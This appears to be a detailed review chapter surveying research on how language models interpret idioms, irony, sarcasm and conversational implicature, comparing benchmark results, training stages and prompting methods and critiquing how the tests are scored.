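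GPT-4o completed 67% of the English idioms. It chose the right meaning for 96% of a sample of those it completed and 90% of those it did not. In Korean it completed only 26%, and it chose the right meaning for 83% of the sampled idioms it completed and 73% of those it did not. So memory helps, but models can often find the meaning without it. Kim and colleagues also found that models did better on idioms whose meaning they rated as easier to infer from the words, and when given an example sentence.

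However, a model's failure to supply an idiom's last word is imperfect evidence that it hasn't memorized the idiom. Someone can know what a proverb means and still forget how it ends, and a model may have read the idiom's definition more often than the idiom itself. The ratings have a similar weakness, because the models gave them after seeing the correct meaning, which may have made the phrases look more transparent.

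A model can't have memorised the meaning of a newly invented idiom. In *Dancing with Deer* (2025), linguists made up ten expressions, including "to wink at Pringles", and defined them in the prompt. GPT-4o correctly interpreted new uses of all ten, including a teacher's complaint that a group who planned to summarise a novel with AI were "trying to teleport Odysseus". This shows that it can apply a definition flexibly in an unfamiliar sentence, though it didn't have to work out the meaning for itself.

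*FFE-Hallu* (2026) tests recall of Persian idioms by checking whether models can tell real ones from fakes. GPT-4o produced the fakes by changing a word in a real saying, reversing its meaning, or placing a well-known figure from Persian culture in a made-up story. The idea for the fakes came from idioms that models had written. One model had changed "strictness" to "beating" in a line from the medieval poet Saadi. A model that remembers a saying only roughly would probably accept such a change.

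Language models may not interpret even familiar idioms quite as people do. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) found that models and people gave idiomatic sentences similar average ratings but agreed less on which sentences were alike.

### Eighteen languages and a bias towards the idiom

The broadest recent test, MIDI, covers both recall and context. Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) present it in *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*. Native speakers collected 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects, excluding English. Each idiom appears in a sentence and a dialogue, and where possible in a literal use as well. The four answer options are the idiom's figurative meaning, its literal meaning, a wrong figurative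 meaning and a wrong literal meaning.

When asked for the figurative meaning without any context, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 95% of the time and GPT-5.2 89%, so recalling the meaning was evidently not their main problem. Neither is its company's latest model. The next table gives their accuracy in context, along with that of two open models. The "high-resource" languages are Chinese, Japanese and Russian, which have plenty of digital text. The twelve "low-resource" ones include Yoruba, Tamil and Kazakh.

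| Accuracy (%) | High-resource, figurative | High-resource, literal | Low-resource, figurative | Low-resource, literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 40.2 | 94.8 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.0 | 35.2 | 86.7 | 58.9 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 96.9 | 43.8 | 76.4 | 53.3 |
| Mixtral (8×7B) | 79.4 | 67.0 | 35.7 | 60.1 |

The strongest models were nearly perfect on idioms but did poorly when the same phrases were meant literally. Almheiri and colleagues also tested the models without context, offering only the two genuine meanings. Gemini chose the figurative meaning 79 percentage points more often than the literal one, while Mixtral, the best model on literal uses, chose the two almost equally often. Weaker models mostly fail irony tests by taking remarks literally, but even strong models make the opposite error with idioms, so "too literal" doesn't describe models' errors in general. In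 both cases, the models may be choosing the meaning the words usually have.

The wording of the question may have made this bias worse, because asking what a phrase "means" sounds like a request for a dictionary definition. Native speakers took it as a question about the passage. They averaged 94% on a sample from nine of the languages, compared with 81% for the best commercial model in each language, but the sample left out Chinese, which supplies almost half of the high-resource material. When Mi and colleagues asked directly whether an English phrase was literal or figurative, GPT-4o did equally well on both. That question would be worth asking about the MIDI passages too.

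*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) avoids such questions by having models continue sentences such as "He kicked the bucket because he was so". A continuation such as "old" or "sick" indicates the figurative reading, and "angry" or "mad" the literal one. The test covered 245 idioms that have plausible literal meanings, and was run both with and without an earlier sentence that settled the meaning.

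GPT-5.2 scored about 90% in MIDI's three medium-resource languages, far above its score in the high-resource ones, but this comparison needs care because the Vietnamese idioms and many of the Indonesian ones have no literal uses. Gemini's score of 98% on the test that Almheiri and colleagues call "reasoning" also needs care, because the models received the idiom's meaning in English along with the passage. Picking out the same meaning from four options is closer to translation than to working out what a speaker meant.

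### Choosing the right figure in a dialogue

Recognising a figure of speech is also easier than knowing which one fits a conversation. In a 2025 test built on FLUTE's examples, models chose one of four expressions to fill a gap in a short English, Korean or Chinese dialogue. The test has 200 items in each language for each of idiom, metaphor, simile and sarcasm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old, had F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.91 on English idioms, 0.73 and 0.78 on metaphors, and only 0.39 and 0.41 on sarcasm. They did best on idioms, as one would expect if models store them as fixed phrases.

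The same models had higher overall scores in English, 0.84 and 0.80, when they only had to label single sentences as figurative or literal. Guessing would score about 0.5 on the labels and 0.25 on the dialogues, so the higher scores don't establish that dialogue is harder. The differences between languages are also difficult to interpret. In Korean the two models did as well on idioms as in English, at 0.90 and 0.95, but scored only 0.57 and 0.53 on metaphors. The idioms had been replaced with Korean ones of similar meaning, whereas the metaphors were adapted from English. For example, politicians can "float" the idea of a tax reform in English, but that image doesn't work in Korean, so the translators had them squeeze the idea out instead.

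## What training and prompting each contribute

Researchers cannot tell from a model's score on idioms or irony which part of its training produced the ability, or how much the score depends on the wording of the question. Pre-training on ordinary text produces a base model, which developers then usually put through supervised fine-tuning on instructions and preference tuning. A prompt adds text to the model's input without changing the network. Researchers have compared the training stages most closely on implicature, using exchanges in which someone answers a question indirectly.

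### Scoring a reply from two probabilities

Esther asks, "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and Juan answers, "I have to work." In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) turned 600 exchanges like this one into pairs of sentences. Both sentences report the exchange in the same words, but one ends with "which means no" and the other with "which means yes". A model gets this example right if it gives the sentence ending in "no" the higher probability.

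The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The two sentences are the same up to the last word, so everything before that word cancels out:

P(sentence with "no") ÷ P(sentence with "yes") = P("no" | earlier words) ÷ P("yes" | earlier words)

Suppose the correct answer to an item is "no", and a model gives "no" a probability of 0.30, "yes" 0.10, and other words such as "that" or "he" the remaining 0.60. The model gets the item right because it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes", and the other words don't count. This scoring method can be used to test base models, which may not follow an instruction to answer yes or no.

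The method can underrate a model that leans towards one of the two words. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" 0.20 after Juan's reply, but "yes" 0.45 and "no" 0.05 when someone answers "Are you having fun?" with "Is the pope Catholic?" The model is marked wrong on Juan's reply because the score depends only on which word is more probable, and the large difference between its probabilities after the two replies doesn't count.

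### Base models in 2022 and 2025

Without examples in the prompt, the base models that Ruis and colleagues tested scored between 51% and 61%. Guessing would give 50%, and people averaged 86%. BlenderBot, which its developers had fine-tuned on conversations, scored only 53%. Models fine-tuned with one instruction per dataset did little better than the base models. Example-level instruction tuning, in which every training example has its own instruction, produced the clear improvement. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some models.

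| | No examples | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, base model | 57.7 | 65.7 | 68.7 |
| Flan-T5, one instruction per dataset | 60.8 | 57.4 | 61.7 |
| Cohere 52B, base model | 58.5 | 63.0 | 65.1 |
| Cohere 52B, example-level tuning | 60.2 | 72.8 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4, example-level tuning | 81.8 | 82.3 | 82.0 |

The two Cohere models provide the best evidence about tuning, because one is a fine-tuned version of the other. Tuning added less than 2 points without examples and about 10 points with one example. Ruis and colleagues suspected that the tuned model could already interpret the replies but needed an example to balance its preference for "yes" or "no". They repeated the test using examples with random answers, and the scores didn't fall, so the examples seem to have shown the model the format rather than taught it about implicature.

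GPT-4 outperformed the tuned Cohere model mostly on conventional hints, such as answering "You know all these people?" with "Some", which almost always implies "not all". The two models performed about equally well on replies whose meaning depends more on the situation, such as turning down a nightcap with "I've gotta get up early".

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, objected that the best-performing models were closed, so nobody outside the companies knew exactly how they had been trained. They repeated the test, without examples, on newer open base models. OLMo-2 scored 71.7% with 7 billion parameters, 70.5% with 13 billion and 75.5% with 32 billion, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, had scored 57.7%. Even a Qwen3 base model with only 0.6 billion parameters reached 63.8%.

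The task and scoring method were the same this time, so most of the difference must come from the models. The OLMo-2 models were trained on 4 to 6 trillion tokens, far more than GPT-3 was. That text may have included test items, since the exchanges come from film scripts and practice English exams, and the collection has been public, with its answers, since 2020. But a base model can evidently score well above chance without instruction tuning.

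Yu and colleagues report this test only for base models, so their results don't show how much tuning would add. Korde and Resnik (2025) ran it on tuned models in *On the Dangers of Naïve Replication*. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 83%, Llama-3.3-70B 84% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 86%. The best OLMo-2 base model scored 75.5%. Tuning probably accounts for part of the gap, but the models also differ in size and training data, and Korde and Resnik scored written answers instead of probabilities.

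Scores based on written answers can be badly wrong. On three of the original prompts, which began "Finish the following text", Cohere's Command R+ scored about 1% because it almost never wrote "yes" or "no". Adding "with yes or no" to the prompts raised its score to about 79%. Forcing models to fill in a data field made their answers easier to read, but scores still depended on wording. When Korde and Resnik renamed the field from "answer_is_yes" to "implicature_value", GPT-4o's score fell from 80% to 70%.

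Some of the answers marked correct are doubtful too. One person asks, "Have you found another school for the children?" and the other replies, "We're still shopping around." The answer key lists this as a yes. Claude reached 89% with five examples, slightly above the human average, and differences at that level may depend on how models answer the faulty items.

Korde and Resnik suggest a test that avoids yes-or-no answers. A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting himself. Juan could say "I have to work, but I'll come anyway", whereas "I can't come, but I'll come anyway" makes no sense. A model that has recognised the implicature should therefore assign a much higher probability to "but I'll come anyway" after the first opening than after the second. The test requires the model's probabilities, which companies generally don't provide for their leading models.

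### Explaining a reply at each stage of training

In AltPrag, Yu and colleagues' main test, models give explanations instead of yes-or-no answers. In one item, two colleagues are leaving work on a Friday, and one asks whether the other is going to the gym. The reply is either "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up" or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both mean yes, but the second is a joke between people who know each other. The model has to explain what each speaker intends and why someone might choose one reply over the other.

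GPT-4o wrote the replies and reference explanations, and three annotators approved 650 of the 1,298 items. GPT-4.1 then scored each tested model's explanation out of ten by comparing it with the reference. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6, and preference-tuned models generally scored 8 or more. This scale has no equivalent of the 50% that guessing would earn on a two-choice question, so a 6 doesn't show how much the base models understood.

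Model size and the amount of training text both seemed to matter. In comparisons between two Llama base models trained on the same text, GPT-4.1 chose the 70-billion-parameter model's explanations over the smaller model's 66% of the time. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model averaged 6.48, slightly better than the 6.13 averaged by a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. The Qwen3 model had trained on 36 trillion tokens and the OLMo-2 model on 4 trillion, although their training texts also differed in kind and quality.

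GPT-4.1 also compared explanations from successive training stages of the same model. The next table shows how often it preferred the later stage.

| Model | Supervised tuning over base (%) | Preference tuning over supervised tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 7B | 73 | 80 |
| OLMo-2, 13B | 72 | 77 |
| OLMo-2, 32B | 43 | 92 |
| OLMoE, 7B | 68 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 74 | 68 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 61 | 90 |

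Yu and colleagues conclude that both kinds of tuning improve pragmatic ability. However, GPT-4.1 rated the largest OLMo-2 model's explanations slightly worse after supervised tuning. The large gains from preference tuning are hard to interpret because it trains a model to write answers that judges like, which is also what this test measures. The gains could therefore come partly from clearer or more polished writing. Two human raters agreed reasonably well with GPT-4.1 on a sample, but good writing might sway people too.

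The base models also had more help here than in the original experiment of Ruis and colleagues, because the prompt here included a general introduction and examples of an assistant answering other questions. This shows a base model that it should answer the question, but not how to interpret the reply. Instruction tuning may have helped in 2022 partly by teaching models to recognise what kind of answer was wanted.

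### Training on written reasons

Fine-tuning can also target implicature directly. In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write a reason before giving an answer. In their main example, Ami asks, "Can you make a cake?" and John replies, "Can birds fly?" A good reason would be that the answer to John's question is obviously yes, so his answer to Ami's must be too, while a bad one would be that his reply is irrelevant.

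The dataset has about 66,200 instances, combining existing collections of indirect answers with about 33,750 new ones written by GPT-4o-mini. The same model wrote the good reasons after being given the right answer. It was less useful for bad reasons because it usually justified the right answer even when prompted to justify the wrong one, so a linguist wrote 50 templates for typical misunderstandings.

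Sravanthi and colleagues used the data in two ways. Supervised tuning showed the models only the good reasons and right answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference tuning, showed them a good response and a bad one together. It adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(good) ÷ π₀(good)) − log(π(bad) ÷ π₀(bad))])

Here π(good) is the model's current probability of producing the good response, and π₀(good) is its probability before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the good response while halving that of the bad one, the loss falls to 0.22.

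The table shows average F1 scores (times 100) on three sets of indirect answers, after training with answers alone or with reasons as well.

| | Before training | Supervised, answers | Supervised, reasons | DPO, answers | DPO, reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 56.5 | 44.8 | 82.3 | 67.9 | 81.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 70.9 | 71.4 | 78.4 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 69.6 | 82.2 | 93.3 | 88.5 | 84.2 |

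Adding reasons to the training data raised the score by about 11 points on average over the six comparisons. More than half of the total gain came from the supervised version of Llama, which answer-only training had made worse. Gemma's result is more impressive because, with reasons, it matched the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which scored 93.1 without such training. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the replies in two of the three test sets, as well as in much of the training data. On the third set, where people wrote the replies, Gemma scored 90.9 and the larger Llama 94.1.

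DPO with reasons lowered Gemma's score. Sravanthi and colleagues cite research suggesting that DPO teaches models to avoid bad responses more than to produce good ones. This can happen because the loss can fall even when the good response becomes less likely, as long as the bad one's likelihood falls more. Their data may have made the problem worse. All the bad reasons came from 50 templates, so a model could learn to avoid the templates' wording without learning anything about implicature.

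To see if the content of the reasons mattered, the researchers replaced good reasons with bad ones. After supervised tuning on the bad reasons, F1 fell as low as 2%. That is far worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question, so the model had learned either to choose the wrong answer or to write something unusable. This shows that models learn from the reasons they see, but because the bad reasons also argued for wrong answers, reasons that supported neither answer would have been a better control.

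### Transfer to other kinds of meaning

Sravanthi and colleagues then gave Gemma tasks it had not trained on. One involved presupposition, which is what a sentence takes for granted. For example, "When did you stop smoking?" presupposes that the listener used to smoke. Another involved reference, or working out what words such as "here" or "she" point to. The table shows F1 scores for the supervised versions.

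| | Before training | Answers only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges used by Ruis and colleagues | 61.4 | 59.7 | 76.4 |
| Presupposition | 17.4 | 19.0 | 44.3 |
| Reference | 15.8 | 4.3 | 69.3 |
| Fig-QA | 62.1 | 58.4 | 63.7 |
| FLUTE | 75.7 | 69.4 | 76.4 |

They report an average improvement of 16 points over training with answers alone. But compared with Gemma before any of this training, scores on figurative language rose only 1.6 points on Fig-QA and 0.7 on FLUTE. The task in the first row also isn't entirely new, since the training data included new replies to the same questions.

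The large gain on presupposition is also partly misleading. Judging by the published precision and recall, the untrained model seems to have given the same answer to nearly every item, which drastically lowers F1. Average recall over the two possible answers, which is 50% for a model that always gives the same one, rose only from 51% to 58%. The improvement on reference is much larger by any measure. But the model scored 4.3 after answer-only training, which suggests that it no longer gave answers in the required form, and this may account for part of the difference.

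The trained model still had trouble with sarcasm. In one item, a speaker who wanted to have dinner with friends gets stuck at work and calls this "lovely". The model treated the word as praise and classified the remark as contradicting a plain statement of the speaker's disappointment.

### What a theory of pragmatics adds to a prompt

A prompt can ask for similar reasoning without training. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, researchers put short summaries of two theories into prompts. In one prompt, they listed Grice's maxims and told the model that a speaker who seems to break one must mean something more than or different from the literal words. They also told the model to use the context to work out the intended meaning.

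The other prompt described Sperber and Wilson's relevance theory, which holds that the literal words are only a clue to what the speaker means, and that listeners look for an interpretation that tells them enough to be worth the effort of working it out. Both prompts told the model to write out its reasoning along these lines before choosing an answer.

The researchers reused five of Hu and colleagues' tasks, and accuracy improved the most on irony. The table shows accuracy on the irony questions for four of the six models.

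| Accuracy on irony (%) | Answer only | Step by step | Grice named | Grice explained | Relevance theory explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69 | 86 | 90 | 92 | 92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 55 | 66 | 64 | 73 | 71 |
| Phi-4 | 74 | 67 | 78 | 90 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64 | 56 | 63 | 72 | 68 |

GPT-4o reached human accuracy on irony with either theory. Most of its 23-point improvement came from reasoning in general, since asking it to think step by step added 17 points. The theory helped Phi-4, an open model with 14 billion parameters, more. Step-by-step reasoning lowered its score, while reasoning with Grice's maxims raised it well above its original level. The 125 irony questions are probably five versions of each of Hu and colleagues' 25 scenes, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

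Any impressive-sounding theory might have had the same effect, so the researchers tried others, including an invented "Distance-Primacy Pragmatic Theory", in which a remark made within 50 centimetres of the listener is always a command and one made from more than three metres away needs no reply. GPT-4o's overall accuracy on the five tasks was 90.0% when the prompt only named this theory and 90.2% when it only named Grice's. Explaining the invented theory lowered accuracy to 86.9%, while explaining Grice's raised it to 94.0%. Naming a theory may therefore help mainly because the word "pragmatic" indicates what kind of question will follow, but explaining Grice's theory improves accuracy further.

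That explanation may also give away part of the answer. In every irony scene from Hu and colleagues, the speaker is ironic, so a prompt that encourages the model to look beyond the literal words favours the right answer. On polite lies, where the model must decide why someone said something untrue, the same prompt lowered the scores of the two smallest models, from 77% to 66% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and from 82% to 72% for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. Testing the prompt on sincere remarks would show whether it makes models better at recognising irony or just more likely to label any remark ironic. When Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues told a model to consider irony, it became less accurate on sincere speech.

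### Sarcasm detection in steps

General step-by-step prompts also often lower scores for detecting sarcasm, and one explanation is that people recognise sarcasm all at once rather than in steps. Yao and colleagues tested this idea in *Is Sarcasm Detection a Step-by-Step Reasoning Process in Large Language Models?* (2024), using prompts that work in steps and prompts that do not. Their "chain of contradiction" has the model identify the surface feeling, then the speaker's real intention, and then compare the two. Their "graph of cues" has it move from one clue to another. Their "bagging of cues" has it judge several random selections of clues separately and then take a vote among those judgements.

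*Pragmatic Metacognitive Prompting Improves LLM Performance on Sarcasm Detection* (2024) compares these methods with a two-stage prompt. The model first analyses what a text implies, what it takes for granted, what the speaker intends, whether the words are positive or negative, whether the speaker is pretending, and what else the text might mean. In a separate request, the model reviews its analysis and decides whether the text is sarcastic. The results for GPT-4o were as follows.

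| Accuracy (%) | Tweets | Sitcom dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 64.0 | 67.2 |
| General step-by-step reasoning | 58.9 | 58.1 |
| Chain of contradiction | 70.8 | 69.4 |
| Graph of cues | 74.0 | 70.7 |
| Bagging of cues | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| Pragmatic metacognitive prompting | 86.7 | 79.4 |

The two methods that proceed in steps did at least as well as the vote on both datasets, and clearly better on tweets, so these results don't support the idea that steps are unsuited to sarcasm. Only general instructions to reason made performance worse on both datasets. A model seems to benefit from written steps if they direct it to the right features of the text.

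The size of the final gain is less certain. The published scores are 79.4% accuracy and 77.7 macro-F1, but the sitcom dataset is half sarcastic, and on such a test that accuracy would give a macro-F1 of at least about 78.5. The metacognitive prompt may have been scored on a different selection of examples from the others. It also asks about pretence and hidden intentions, which could make a model more likely to label sincere texts as sarcastic. *Nek Minit* (2025) applies a version of the prompt to Australian and Indian English, but tests it only on sarcastic texts, where a model that always answered "sarcastic" would get a perfect score.

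### Asking about the speaker's mind

Cao and colleagues tried two reasoning prompts on their English and Chinese test, which combines written scenes, television dialogue and short exchanges. In one they told the model to think step by step, and in the other they asked it what the speaker really thought, felt or intended. In both cases the model first wrote out its reasoning, which they then gave back to it with the question and answer options. The table shows average accuracy across all tasks, in English and then Chinese.

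| | Direct answer | Step by step | Speaker's mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 93.5 / 92.9 | 93.3 / 92.2 | 91.8 / 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.2 / 86.2 | 82.9 / 83.6 | 84.9 / 86.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.2 / 75.3 | 73.7 / 75.7 | 74.6 / 78.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.8 / 54.3 | 67.4 / 57.5 | 70.6 / 60.8 |

Gemini, the strongest model, had little room to improve. It gained from neither prompt and did slightly worse when asked about the speaker's mind. The other three models did better with that prompt in both languages, though DeepSeek's gain in Chinese was under half a point. Step-by-step reasoning helped most with the short exchanges, which come from the same collection Ruis and colleagues used. It raised accuracy on these exchanges by an average of 5.7 points in English and 3.4 in Chinese across all eight models.

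The prompts also changed the kind of mistakes models made. On the written English scenes, literal answers made up 79% of errors when models responded directly, 80% when they reasoned step by step and 73% when they were asked about the speaker's mind. On the Chinese scenes, the share also rose slightly with step-by-step reasoning and fell by more with the question about the speaker's mind. On television dialogue, it rose by 2 to 4 points with step-by-step reasoning and fell by less than 2 points with the question.

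Literal answers can make up a larger share of a model's errors because the model makes fewer mistakes of other kinds. Multiplying each share by the overall error rate roughly estimates how often models chose the literal answer.

| Literal errors, as a percentage of all answers | Direct answer | Step by step | Speaker's mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| English scenes | 21 | 20 | 17 |
| Chinese scenes | 21 | 21 | 18 |
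| English television | 26 | 28 | 24 |
| Chinese television | 25 | 26 | 21 |

Step-by-step reasoning barely changed how often models wrongly chose the literal meaning on written scenes, and slightly increased it on television dialogue. Asking about the speaker's mind reduced these errors everywhere, but on written scenes models sometimes rejected the literal meaning and still missed the intended one. The most successful prompt asked what the speaker meant "beyond the literal meaning", which is itself a clue that the literal answer is probably wrong.

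### Whether a prompt adds an ability or reveals one

Several results suggest that prompts mostly help models use what they already know. When a prompt explaining Grice's maxims helps, it does so without adding information about the people in the story. For the models Ruis and colleagues checked, examples with random answers worked as well as examples with correct ones. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models had realistic expectations about the price of a kettle but did not use them when interpreting an exaggeration.

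Written reasoning can also help a model work through a problem in steps, because a network performs a limited amount of computation for each token but can build on what it has already written. In one exchange from Ruis and colleagues, someone asks if there is a bus to the station and is told, "You can't rely on it." Even with five examples, GPT-4 took this as a no with all six versions of the prompt. When it reasoned first, it used knowledge it already had to note that the speaker was implying that a bus existed but might be late, and it answered yes with five of the six.

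With five examples, reasoning raised GPT-4's score from 82.0% to 86.5% but lowered the score of a weaker OpenAI model, text-davinci-001, from 74.5% to 67.3%. A model benefits from reasoning only if it writes useful steps. Sravanthi and colleagues tried to train small models to do this, and mostly succeeded on questions like those in the training data. Even then, 29% of Gemma's wrong answers followed a reason that another model judged correct. For example, Gemma said that a person with "a number of things to do" probably had significant plans for the weekend, then answered that the person had no big plans.

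Newer reasoning models write such steps without a special prompt. Developers train them by rewarding reasoning that leads to correct answers, especially on mathematics and programming problems where a computer can check the result. A general request to think step by step should therefore help these models less. Cao and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning or kept it to a minimum, so their experiment doesn't show how much this training helps with implied meaning. Gemini-3.5-Flash still answered over 90% of the questions about implied meaning correctly.

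Reasoning has had mixed effects in related tests. De Haan and colleagues found that it helped Claude with some altered stories about false beliefs, while Gong and colleagues found that more reasoning sometimes lowered scores. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1 found irony too often, with or without reasoning. Reasoning may help most when a model has to keep track of who knows what, and least when the model has misunderstood what counts as irony. Running one model at several levels of reasoning on matched ironic remarks, sincere remarks and lies would test this directly.

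## Replying to what was meant, and producing irony

In most tests of irony and implicature, a model chooses what a speaker meant from a list of possible answers. The list shows that the words may have a second meaning, and it includes that meaning. When someone is ironic with a chatbot, the model has to reply without this help.

Some prompts give even more help. In *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs*, Kang (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash choose between two interpretations of each remark. The instructions explained that interpretations can be literal or implied, and that speakers convey hidden meanings. Twenty people answered 92% of the questions correctly, and 99% of those about sarcasm. A model with the same score would have shown that it can pick the better of two readings, but it might not have found that reading without the list, and it might still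 have replied unsuitably.

### Continuing the conversation

Yerukola, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Pope Catholic?*, instead had models play the listener in a conversation and answer the speaker in one sentence. They used 85 stories from the test by Hu and colleagues, 25 with irony and 20 each with metaphors, indirect requests and breaches of Grice's maxims.

To score the answers, GPT-4 wrote two comparison dialogues for each story. The speaker plainly states her real meaning in one and the mistaken literal meaning in the other, and the listener responds to what she said. GPT-4 then judged which response the model's answer resembled more. In one story, Annie asks Kelly how many books she plans to read over the summer, and Kelly says she has a list of a million. "That sounds like a great plan" counts as understanding Kelly, while "That's quite an ambitious reading list" counts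 as taking her literally.

Five open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters averaged 50 to 55%, where chance is 50%. They did best on indirect requests and worse than chance on breached conversational maxims, as when someone talking about a bad date suddenly remarks on the pleasant day. They did better on those remarks when they only had to choose between the intended meaning and the literal one. On average, responding was harder than detecting the intended meaning, though the gap varied with the model and the kind of language.

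Mistral-7B reached 60% when it wrote out the speaker's intention before replying, and 75% when the researchers told it the intention and the figure of speech. Yerukola and colleagues conclude that models have trouble both inferring a speaker's intention and using it.

Some of the remaining errors probably come from the scoring. GPT-4's verdicts matched individual human judges' 77% of the time, and the judges agreed with each other 80% of the time. If GPT-4 and the judges all made mistakes at random, GPT-4 misjudged about 15% of the replies, so even a model that always understood the speaker would have scored about 85%. Mistral's 75% is not far below that, but random scoring mistakes can't explain scores close to 50%.

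The standard was also rather strict. A friend who understood Kelly's exaggeration might still call her reading list ambitious. The prompt ruled out non-literal language, so models could not play along with a joke, as people often do. Scoring replies written by people would have shown how many sensible answers fail the test, but nobody did this.

### Later tests of replies

The closest later test, *XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), finds a similar gap in requests for help rather than in irony. It contains 8,115 questions in which the person asking has misunderstood the problem. About 1,700 come from programming and other advice forums, and a language model wrote nearly all the rest from how-to articles. In one model-written question, someone whose frosting keeps sliding off her cupcakes asks what she can add to thicken it. The cupcakes are still warm, so the most useful answer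 is to let them cool. The strongest models scored between 0.75 and 0.92 out of 1 for answering the literal request, but 0.33 to 0.71 for addressing the underlying goal. In a multiple-choice version, models preferred the more useful answer up to 84% of the time. Telling them the underlying goal improved their written answers, but they still fell short of people's.

The comparison with people is less reliable. On the forum questions, human answers identified the misunderstanding 79 to 90% of the time, and models at most 63%. But the researchers found these questions by searching for discussions in which somebody had explicitly pointed out such a misunderstanding, so the human answers were unusually likely to mention it. The baker's question also differs from irony, because an ironic speaker expects the listener to recognise what she means. The baker doesn't know that the cupcakes are the problem,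 so she isn't hinting at it, and a model needs to know about baking to help her.

*Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025) comes closer to testing irony, because it puts each remark in two situations, one where it is direct and one where it is indirect. Models answered multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and human experts assessed the open-ended answers. Most models did significantly worse when the remarks were indirect, with the exception of Claude 3 Opus.

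Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *ParaS2S*, tested spoken replies to sarcasm that only the speaker's voice revealed. Suppose a user tells a voice assistant, "It looks like you've outdone yourself with these answers!" If she sounds sincere, "Thank you! I'm glad my answers were helpful" is a suitable reply. If she sounds sarcastic, that reply takes her literally and ignores her complaint. A reply to what she meant would be "it sounds like you might not be happy with the answers", followed by a question about what was missing.

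An automatic judge scored the replies from 1 to 5. A model that thanks the user both times tends to get a 5 and a 1, which average 3. On sarcasm, OpenAI's gpt-4o-audio-preview scored 2.96, Gemini 3.26 and Qwen2.5-Omni 2.94. A system that turned the speech into text first, and so lost the tone of voice, scored 3.01. Human experts rated three voice models' replies to sarcasm lower, between 2.3 and 2.6.

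Yang and colleagues then trained another model, Kimi-Audio, on example dialogues and rewarded it for suitable replies. Its sarcasm score rose from 2.67 to 4.54. The rewards imitated the automatic judge, and the training speech came from the same kind of synthetic source as the test, so the gain may be smaller with real users. But a model that gave the same reply to both tones could not score that highly, so the trained model must have been responding to the voice.

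### Telling a model what kind of reply the user wants

In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) studied whether people prefer a model's replies when it has information about the user's goal. They wrote 30 messages to a chatbot, ten each from users who want information, want guidance or want to express a feeling.

In their first experiment, 51 people and five models sorted the messages into these three groups. GPT-4o chose the most common human answer for 26 of the 30 messages, GPT-4 for 22, Mistral-7B for 16, Llama 2 for 15 and GPT-3.5 for 10, the number expected from guessing. For a typical message, 72% of people chose the most common answer, so GPT-4o probably agreed with the majority more often than the average participant. But sorting messages by purpose is much easier than working out exactly what someone is hinting at, and some of the messages contain no hint. In one,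 a user who struggles with deadlines openly asks the model to recommend "effective strategies or tools".

In the second experiment, 84 people rated replies for relevance and quality on five-point scales. Half the replies came from models whose prompt named the user's purpose, and the rest came from models whose prompt did not. Naming the purpose significantly raised both ratings overall. For messages seeking guidance and messages expressing feelings, relevance rose by 0.25 and 0.36 points respectively, and quality by 0.40 and 0.33. The gains for messages seeking information were smaller and not significant, but the differences between the three groups could be due to chance.

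The researchers stated the user's purpose in the prompt, so these gains don't show that the models became better at inferring it. The prompt also described a suitable reply, for instance one with "actionable steps or directions", and people may just have liked the steps. A control prompt that asked for steps without mentioning the user's purpose would help separate the effect of the steps from the effect of stating the purpose.

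In the third experiment, 29 people compared ten pairs of replies side by side and chose the guided reply in 196 of 290 comparisons (68%). Hota and Jokinen had drawn the pairs from those whose earlier ratings differed by more than two points, so the result confirms that people notice large differences but doesn't estimate how often they would prefer guided replies in general.

### Choosing a remark the listener will see through

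To be ironic, a speaker has to choose a remark that the particular listener will recognize as insincere. Amy can ironically tell Cathy that they gave a superb performance, since they both know they didn't, but if she says the same thing to Bob, who missed the show, he may believe her.

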